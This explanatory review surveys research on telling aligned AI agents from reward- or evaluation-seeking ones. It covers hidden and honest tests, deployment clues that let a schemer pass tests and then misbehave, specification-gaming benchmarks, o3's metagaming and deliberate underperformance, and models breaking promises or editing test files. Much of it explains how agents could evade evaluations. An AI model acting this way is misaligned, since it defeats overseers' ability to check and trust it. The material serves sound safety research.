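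An agent that gets even a little value from doing the job properly can be impossible to catch. Suppose it gains 1 from the bad action in deployment and 0.1 from the good one. Nine hidden tests are then enough to make it take the good action every time, according to a formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can't tell tests from deployment, but the manager doesn't learn that it is misaligned.

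### An agent that only wants to pass

The misaligned agents described so far, like schemers, care about what happens in deployment and value a pass only as a way to get there. A pure evaluation optimiser values the pass itself and gains nothing from a back door. It has no reason to take the bad action in any test that would penalise it, hidden or not, so hidden tests of this kind never expose it. If the manager was 50% confident that her agent was good before these tests, she should still be 50% confident after it passes a thousand of them.

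This limitation may matter a lot in practice. Mallen's follow-up essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026), argues that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

Hidden tests do change how such an agent behaves. When the manager had it correct old pay slips in March, nobody graded the work. If she secretly grades some of these jobs, and the agent can't tell which, it has a reason to do all of them well. For a pure evaluation optimiser, any chance of a grade is enough. If the agent also dislikes effort, and gives the effort of doing a job well a tenth of the weight it gives a pass, the manager has to grade more than one job in ten.

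But the agent does well only at what the grader scores. If the hidden test checks the pay but not the bank details, then on every job the agent will get the pay right and may neglect the bank details. A manager can extend good behaviour to more qualities of the work by widening what the test covers. If she only hides the test, the good behaviour extends to more jobs, but she will still get the distorted effort that the multi-task models predict, even on work she never grades.

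Kovařík and colleagues find a similar limit for misaligned agents by adding a third action, "pretend", which serves the agent's aims as well as possible without risking detection. A misaligned agent that could pretend would never comply. More tests therefore don't help with harms the evaluator can't detect.

A developer might still expose an evaluation optimiser by grading something it didn't expect her to grade. For example, she could leave privacy out of training and then audit how the agent handles private data. In the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training for this purpose. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a good agent with poor skills might also fail, as might a schemer that had learned to cut corners to get through training. The check also loses its value if the developer trains on it, because the agent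 will learn to pass it.

### Varying what the tests cover

A developer who can't test every quality can at least keep the agent unsure which ones she will test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this idea for benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*, where the strategic player is the company that trains an AI model. The evaluator wants the model to do well on everything that matters to society, but she knows only some of the tasks this involves. Truong and colleagues prove that if she publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out, no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome.

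Their alternative is to keep the tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The company then does best to maximise its expected score, giving each task a weight that depends on how likely it thinks that task is to come up. The loss to society is at most:

4B × TV

B is the most that the score on any task can differ between models. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the company's expectations about the test differ from the true importance of the tasks.

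The earlier two-quality payroll example shows how much the agent's expectations about the test can matter. A pure evaluation optimiser tested only on pay produced a true value of 1.00. If it thinks pay and privacy are equally likely to be tested, it divides its effort evenly and reaches the ideal value of 1.41. If it thinks privacy has only a 10% chance of being tested, the value is 1.10.

The manager could benefit in this way even without a privacy test, as long as the agent thought she might have one. But the agent would have to reason about what its graders might check, because training never rewards a quality that no grader scores.

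A score based on one random task is also very noisy. Averaging over k tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the scores across tasks. But in a repeated evaluation, every task the evaluator uses reveals something about what she tests. If privacy hasn't come up in 50 rounds, the company will reasonably conclude that it probably never will.

For a company that starts with accurate expectations, Truong and colleagues show that the loss after t rounds is at most:

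4B × kt / (kt + F)

Here F is the number of tasks that matter. The loss can never exceed B, so this formula is informative only while kt is less than a third of F. If F is 400, that allows 133 rounds at one task per round, but only eight at 16.

The evaluator can counteract the leak by correcting her own blind spots, for instance when users report failures that no test predicted. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using 400 tasks built from exam questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The evaluator began with only the 90 tasks that didn't involve four of the eight underlying skills. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and faster when she used more tasks per round. With correction, it rose and then fell. All the losses were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulation supports the predicted pattern but doesn't suggest a large problem.

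Faster correction lets the evaluator use more tasks at once. If she replaces a share ρ of her test distribution each round, Truong and colleagues' rule of thumb for the best number is:

k = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

With 400 tasks, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 10%, she should use three or four. The rule gives equal weight to a unit of variance and a unit of lost performance, which a real evaluator may not accept. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, which the model does not account for.

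### Signs that the work is real

Hidden tests depend on the agent being unable to tell them from real work, but it may notice clues. Chen and colleagues prove that imperfect clues don't defeat screening in the long run, provided that every clue the agent might see in deployment also sometimes appears in tests. The manager could therefore include a realistic bank confirmation in some of her tests.

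A clue that appears only in deployment is much more damaging. Suppose that 60% of real jobs contain one, and that the misaligned agent again gains 1 from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If it takes the bad action when it sees a clue and the good action otherwise, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from deployment, which is better than nothing. With four or more tests, this is its best strategy, so it passes every test and then misbehaves on 60% of real jobs.

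More generally, the agent can benefit from behaving perfectly in tests if the clue appears in more than 1/(R + 1) of real jobs, where R is the value of the bad action to the agent. If R is 99, a clue in slightly more than 1% of real jobs is enough.

Such clues may be hard to avoid, because recognising a fake situation can be easier than creating a convincing one. *When can we trust model evaluations?* cites Paul Christiano's example of an agent that waits to see the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number. The agent can check the factors by multiplying them, but an evaluator who can't factor the number can't show them to the agent in a test.

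An agent could use a more ordinary clue, which is how much its current situation would cost to stage and whether anyone would pay that much. A spreadsheet of invented employees costs almost nothing to make, but a working payroll department with years of consistent emails, tax filings and bank records would cost a great deal to fake, especially if the agent could open any file. Important jobs tend to need a lot of real information, so they are often the most expensive to fake. A patient agent could therefore behave well until it gets a job that no evaluator could afford to stage.

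The developer could respond by restricting what the agent can see, but she would have to do so in real use as well as in tests. If only the tests lack internet access, for example, an agent with access can tell that the work is real. The restriction may also make the agent useless, since it can't run a payroll without knowing what people earn. She could instead build the test surroundings as the agent explores them, and rewind the agent whenever it notices a mistake in them, although in a long task she might have to rewind a long way.

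The cheapest way to make a realistic test is probably to reuse real work. The payroll company already has last month's records, so it can run the job again as a test, as long as it hides the evidence that the staff have already been paid. Even perfect copies would have to be run often to catch rare misbehaviour before it happened in a real job. If the company ran one hidden test for every real job, and the agent misbehaved rarely and at random, there would be a 50% chance that it first misbehaved in a test. With nine tests for every real job, the chance would be 90%.

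A pure evaluation optimiser that concludes it is not under test no longer has a reason to do good work, though this doesn't give it a reason to do harm. Mallen distinguishes agents that always act on the possibility of being in training, however unlikely it seems, from agents whose other motives gain influence as they become confident that they are in deployment. Training favours the first type, because the second may put in less effort when it mistakes training for deployment. This pressure could be weak if the agent becomes more confident that it is in deployment during real use than it ever was during training.

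### Honest tests

In Mallen's thought experiment, a reward-seeker accepts an offer of high reward and a deployment-seeker declines it. A developer could turn this into a real test, called an "honest test", by putting the agent in an isolated container, truthfully explaining the situation and giving it full control of its own weights and training process, so that it can set its reward to the maximum. Honest tests could expose some of the agents that hidden tests miss.

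The developer's promise is cheap talk to the agent, because she wants the agent to believe her whether or not she means to keep it, and the agent can't check. She might stop the run as soon as the agent tries to take the reward, and then train the behaviour away. Suppose that ordinary good conduct earns 0.9, the promised reward is the maximum of 1, and the agent gets nothing if she stops the run. The agent should take the offer only if it is more than 90% confident that she will keep her promise. If she could offer a reward of 10, it would only need to be more than 9% confident.

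Taking the offer is strong evidence that an agent is misaligned, but a refusal may mean little. Suppose half of agents are good and always refuse, while the rest seek reward and accept only if they believe the promise. If half of the reward-seekers believe it, a refusal raises the probability that the agent is good from 50% to 67%. If none of them believe it, the probability stays at 50%.

Mallen suggests that the developer could build a reputation for honesty or train the agent to believe her, but warns that both may fail. Hidden tests could make an honest reputation harder to earn, because they involve regularly presenting staged situations as real. If an agent takes the offer and the developer then trains it to refuse, it may keep its interest in reward and learn only to disbelieve such offers, in which case she will learn less from her next honest test.

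## Experiments: telling the two agents apart when both pass

If the payroll tests are sound, a good agent and an evaluation optimiser hand in the same program. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case in which the grader rewards something the principal doesn't want. Some researchers create one by planting a fault in the tests, and others by changing what a model believes about its grader. Earlier experiments addressed the simpler question of whether a rising score meant better work.

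### Two earlier results

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured Goodhart's law in models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the principal. The team trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score that the large reward model gave its answers, which they called the gold reward.

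The gold reward rose at first and then fell. When the team generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy rated highest, the gold reward followed this formula:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, so it grows as optimisation changes the model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

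Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy had equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping training early, though the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming experiment with human reviewers. Training rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the programs, but the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs they accepted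 rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The results were similar for questions about long passages. Training with a reward model that imitated human judgements of answers and arguments raised reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

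*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the 2022 result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It found over-optimisation there too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that most research still takes the proxy as given and doesn't examine how much optimisation a particular set of preference data can support.

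None of this requires the model to know it has a grader. Training can select convincing answers just as it selected the fake payroll program, whatever the model is aiming for. But newer models do sometimes reason about how someone will score their work.

### Eight tasks with a loophole

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight environments in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users don't want.

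| Environment | Loophole |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withhold the rating link from rude customers |
| Data entry | Invent an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Log an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming (easy and hard versions) | Pass a test that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Pick a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
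| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick a misaligned action that carries a high reward |

The customer-service and email environments include a comparison to separate gaming from mistakes. In customer service, a model may omit the rating link by mistake, so the researchers measure only how much more often it omits the link for rude customers than for friendly ones.

Every frontier model in the study used the loopholes at least some of the time in most of the environments. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have replaced all three.

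The team also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its starting value. The smallest rise was in Olmo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others, perhaps because these models had trained on many coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater tendency to, since some earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder environments to cheat.

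Instructions reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Letting models give up worked less well on the programming problems. Forbidding the relevant trick reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed anyway, and nearly eliminated it in the sales environment. A real developer would probably get less from such a ban, because she wouldn't know in advance which tricks to forbid.

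These rates don't reveal why a model used a loophole, because an agent that had merely misunderstood its developers' wishes might do the same.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model's written reasoning might reveal its motive. Researchers at OpenAI studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given. In one coding task that could not be done honestly, a model's reasoning discussed whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround.

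The researchers tracked this reasoning through part of the capabilities training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples containing a remark that the model might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in capability evaluations. In an environment that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase.

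The researchers don't treat metagaming as misalignment in itself, because it accompanied both good and bad actions. In one environment, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and reward, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this stretch of training. The researchers are still concerned about metagaming because a model has to reason about oversight to evade it deliberately, and because a model that behaves well because it expects monitoring may behave differently when it expects none.

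OpenAI's later alignment training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the log-falsification environment it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

### Changing a belief about the grader

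A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention the belief and then ignore it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the grader's influence on behaviour directly, by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour follows. The paper, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

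The obvious way to tell the two agents apart is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users against the stated grader because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. Tests using this method also showed no increase in reward-seeking over o3's training, which the researchers take as a sign that the method was failing.

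They used synthetic document fine-tuning instead, which means training a model further on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, company memos, academic papers and other texts set in a world where the belief was true. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model has no such behaviour to copy. The prompts for its later coding tasks don't mention the grader's preference.

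The beliefs mostly concerned harmless Python style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A model that is not optimising for its grader's approval has little reason to change its quotation marks to suit the grader.

Changing one belief wasn't enough to tell the agents apart, because models drew conclusions from it about what other people wanted. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it obeyed. A good agent could likewise learn that graders reward a certain style, infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

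The final method therefore sets the grader against another party. Suppose that the other party is the users, and the choice is between ordinary loops and list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model. Copy A learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and copy B learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculate:

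gap = (share of A's programs with comprehensions) − (share of B's programs with comprehensions)

An evaluation optimiser that fully believed the documents would always use comprehensions as copy A and never as copy B, so its gap would be +100 percentage points. An agent that served the users would do the opposite and have a gap of −100. An agent that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

To average over different choices of style, the researchers replace each share R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, compared with only 1.4 for a rise from 50% to 59%.

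They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each of which they had trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always pointed to the party the version had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

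Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training did move it towards users. If they are right, the method still works, but the failure is a reason to trust changes between two versions of a model more than the size of any single gap.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little.

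The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and in a scenario about keeping promises. The evidence was mixed on a set of longer coding exercises and a set of ethical dilemmas.

A model's use of quotation marks harms nobody, so the team also tested honesty. In the promise scenario, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but gets access only if it promises a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

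| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any fine-tuning, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Most of the gap comes from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. That copy usually kept its word, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on the grader, and an evaluator who saw only the 9% figure could easily mistake this copy for a trustworthy model. The same pattern appeared in a scenario where the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

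In some transcripts the conflict is explicit. The late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example that involved no fine-tuning. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. These transcripts were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

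### Models trained to cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was:

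| Model | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that training had made these models more responsive to the grader in general. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the figures.

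The 33 points were for the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released after safety training, whereas the o3 checkpoints had received none. Favouring the grader is therefore not confined to unfinished models, although the link with promise-breaking comes only from the o3 checkpoints.

### Other explanations for the gap

Later checkpoints might simply remember the documents better, and they did mention the documents more often in their reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the samples in which a model correctly recalled a preference, the gap still grew. But this check used very little data, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on ten of the 14 evaluations.

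Selective memory is harder to rule out. When the o3 checkpoints referred to the documents in their reasoning, they almost always recalled the grader's preferences and hardly ever anyone else's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks because it remembered that the grader rewarded them, and it showed no sign of remembering that the leadership preferred the opposite. A good agent that had also forgotten the leadership's preference might have done the same, since it would have seen no conflict.

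The researchers reply that selective memory may itself be a product of reward-seeking. In their checks, each of the three versions of gpt-oss-120b best recalled the preferences of the party it had learned to please. The o3 checkpoints could also state the preferences accurately when asked directly, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. In most of the coding tasks, however, it remains unclear whether the model weighed two preferences or thought of only one.

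A model may also accept some beliefs more easily than others. After long experience of automated grading, it might find it plausible that graders care about quotation marks but absurd that OpenAI's leadership does. The researchers asked early and late checkpoints how realistic the documents were. The ratings fell slightly from early to late checkpoints for all parties, with no clear advantage for the grader. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how deeply it absorbs the contents.

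The stable gaps between users, leadership and the EU law don't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints became equally more responsive to every party. If they did, the stronger pulls from users and the EU law would still cancel out when the two conflicted, but any small existing lean towards the grader would grow. The honesty results are hard to explain by a small initial lean alone, but this possibility makes it less certain that training specifically increased the grader's influence.

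Implanted beliefs may also differ from those a model forms in ordinary training. The documents' description of "the grader" might not match the model's own concept of it. The fine-tuning may have altered more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the original and fine-tuned models across a broad range of unrelated tasks. They had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results. If the method found no gap in a new model, it could therefore be because the model was not reward-seeking or because it had not adopted the beliefs.

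The team searched about 80,000 samples and found only one in which a model wondered whether the implanted information was fake. The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. In the discussion of their forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which will be better at noticing that the implanted facts don't fit with everything else they know.

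### Seeing a cheat accepted

A model can also learn what its grader accepts from surrounding work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code that singled out the test cases and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

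When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, although it had sometimes cheated in CheatBench. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

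Some of the effect came from agents' beliefs about the grader. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had seen no one else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

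The 68% who still copied may have been using the cheat as a source of working code, since no honest solution could pass. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain much of gpt-5.6-luna's copying either, because its copying rate fell only from 95% to 81% when a note in the record admitted that the test was faulty. The older gpt-4.1's rate fell further, from 86% to 44%, so more of its agents may have taken the accepted cheat as a guide to what the principal wanted.

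Earlier cheating also affected later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, so the effect seems to have depended on the conversation. Vaid also placed one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents without labelling any work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

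For the payroll manager, this means an agent with a clean record working alone may still cheat in a shared code repository, where it could treat one accepted hard-coded answer as both permission and a template. However, Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid had planted the original cheat.

### Passing as a means or an end

An agent can follow its grader for different reasons. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding retraining. In the promise scenario, a deployment-seeker of the kind Redwood Research describes would side with the grader if it thought high scores would keep it in use, and so would a schemer. All three agents could therefore show the same large gap under contrastive belief updates.

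To separate these motives, an experimenter has to make a high score bad for the agent in some other way. In one environment from OpenAI's metagaming study, the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment, then answers a set of questions. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of capabilities training, and the released version of o3 did so in 10.8%.

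An agent that cared only about its score on the questions would never deliberately underperform. OpenAI thinks the model was motivated at least partly by the consequences for deployment or for its capabilities, which suggests that it was not purely an evaluation optimiser, at least in those samples. But the released model was metagaming in 54.5% of samples. In some of them, it might have decided that a hidden grader would reward a low score, in which case underperforming was another attempt to pass.

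These experiments also reveal little about work that nobody grades, such as the March pay slips. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader quoted in the discussion of the forum post. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of a grader, the model showed fewer of the habits that its graders encouraged and earned less reward. Most of the changes were in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no dramatic rise in misaligned behaviour. This result is mildly reassuring, but a model that is less aware of its grader may still behave differently from one that is certain it has no grader.

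## Experiments: how truthfully language models report

The payroll manager can rarely study her agent's motives, so she mostly has to judge it by what it writes. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts how much an unverifiable report can convey when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. Economists first tested that prediction on people, and researchers have since used language models as the senders.

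### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had students play a simple version of the game. In each round a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the computer's number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a gap, d. No two students played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

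The table uses figures from the working paper *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003). A correlation of 1 between number and message means the message revealed the number, and 0 means it revealed nothing. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Gap d | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: observed | Message and choice: predicted | Message and choice: observed |
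|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But except at the smallest gap, senders revealed more than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. With a gap of 4, where messages carry no information in equilibrium, receivers averaged 65.8 points but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders gained from this trust, averaging 36.9 points instead of 29.5.

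Some senders always told the truth. Others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, which works only if the receiver believes it. Some receivers believed the messages, and others subtracted the gap. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of the students to types like these. Over a session of 31 rounds, the students did not clearly move towards equilibrium.

### Language models add their bias to the truth

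Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias b and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. The study covered eight models, five levels of bias and 39,569 messages. A statistical program played the receiver. It used the model's other messages to estimate what each kind of message tended to mean, then chose the average state consistent with the message it received.

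The researchers measured how much the messages revealed by:

normalised information = I(state; action) / H(state)

H is the uncertainty about the state before the message arrives, and I is how much knowing the receiver's resulting action reduces that uncertainty. The measure is 1 if the messages reveal the state fully and 0 if they reveal nothing.

| Bias b | Models' average | Most informative equilibrium |
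|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

The models mostly announced the state plus their bias. With a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, a typical message was "0.62". Cai and Wang's students did much the same when they named the number they wanted. In the theory, the sender exaggerates further once the receiver learns to correct for the bias, but the models did not.

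Their exaggeration did the receiver little harm. A receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the exact state. One who took every number at face value would be off by 0.12, an average squared loss of about 0.014, which is less than half the loss of 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

The model's messages were about equally informative whether it was told to maximise its own payoff or told that honesty was important.

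One possible explanation is that the models couldn't work out a more strategic reply. To test this, the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, without saying where the boundaries lie. The four reasoning models then often stated a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

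These models may have remembered the intervals from textbooks instead of deriving them. To check, the researchers specified more intervals in the prompt than any equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this false hint and stated the true intervals in up to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, and instead wrote labels such as "Interval 9". It might have calculated the intervals in the first test, or it might produce whatever division the prompt suggests.

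The study nearly reported the opposite result for GPT-5.5. The original program took the first number in each message and fitted a single line to all of them. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, as if both numbers were on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and normalised information of 0.170. After the researchers changed the program to treat intervals, labels and plain numbers separately, it found six intervals and normalised information of 0.540. They also added a direct check of the wording that uses no statistical fitting.

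The most important limitation is that vagueness would not have paid. Because the receiver always chooses the average state that fits a message, a sender's average loss is:

sender's loss = receiver's loss + b²

The sender therefore does best when the receiver knows the exact state. When the hint led models towards the equilibrium intervals, it raised their own loss in 29 of 32 cases.

A single message of "0.74" for a state of 0.50 could still have misled a receiver who had learned to subtract 0.12. But if a model had inflated every message by this much, the receiver would have learned to subtract more. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models were honest on principle or would mislead a receiver when they stood to gain from it.

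The payoffs were also just numbers in a prompt, and none of the models had been trained on them. An evaluation optimiser would have had reason to pursue them only if it took them to be its grader's score.

### Senders that learn from results

A sender trained inside the game has a direct incentive to raise its own payoff. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulated a sender and a receiver, each a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusting to its own payoffs, and the pair settled into equilibrium play. Messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew, and at intermediate biases they conveyed about as much as in the best or second-best equilibrium.

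Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a learning sender with a receiver who always knows the sender's current policy and responds as well as possible to it. For each state and message, the sender keeps an estimate of what it expects to earn. After each round it updates the estimate for the message it sent:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

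Here α sets how fast it learns. It chooses messages with high estimates more often, and sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

In the paper's main set-up, every stable result achieved at least 98% of the possible gain when interests coincided. The random messages kept these results below 100%. A receiver who knows that any message might be random responds cautiously, which gives the sender a reason to exaggerate even though both want the same thing.

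When the sender wanted higher actions than the receiver did, no stable result existed. In simulations, the sender used a single message for all the high states and revealed the low ones almost exactly, but in a changing code. The code kept changing because, in each low state, the sender could gain by sending the message for the state just above. The receiver then adjusted, and the process began again. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

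The two studies make different assumptions about the receiver, which probably explains why one sender settled down and the other did not. Calvano's receiver keeps up with every change in the code. The payroll manager sees too few reports to do that, so she might interpret this month's report using last month's code. A developer who regularly compares reports with known answers would be better able to keep up with changes.

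Both studies used simple algorithms that store a value for each option, so their results may not carry over to language models. But training on the receiver's response was enough to make the algorithms exaggerate, even though they had no concept of lying.

### When some claims can be checked

Real reports usually mix claims a reader can check with claims they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game with both kinds of claim. The sender might represent a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. The sender has 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and decides what to claim. The receiver can make only a few checks before estimating all the facts. Each claim and each check reduces a player's payoff, and the sender incurs a penalty if a check exposes a false claim.

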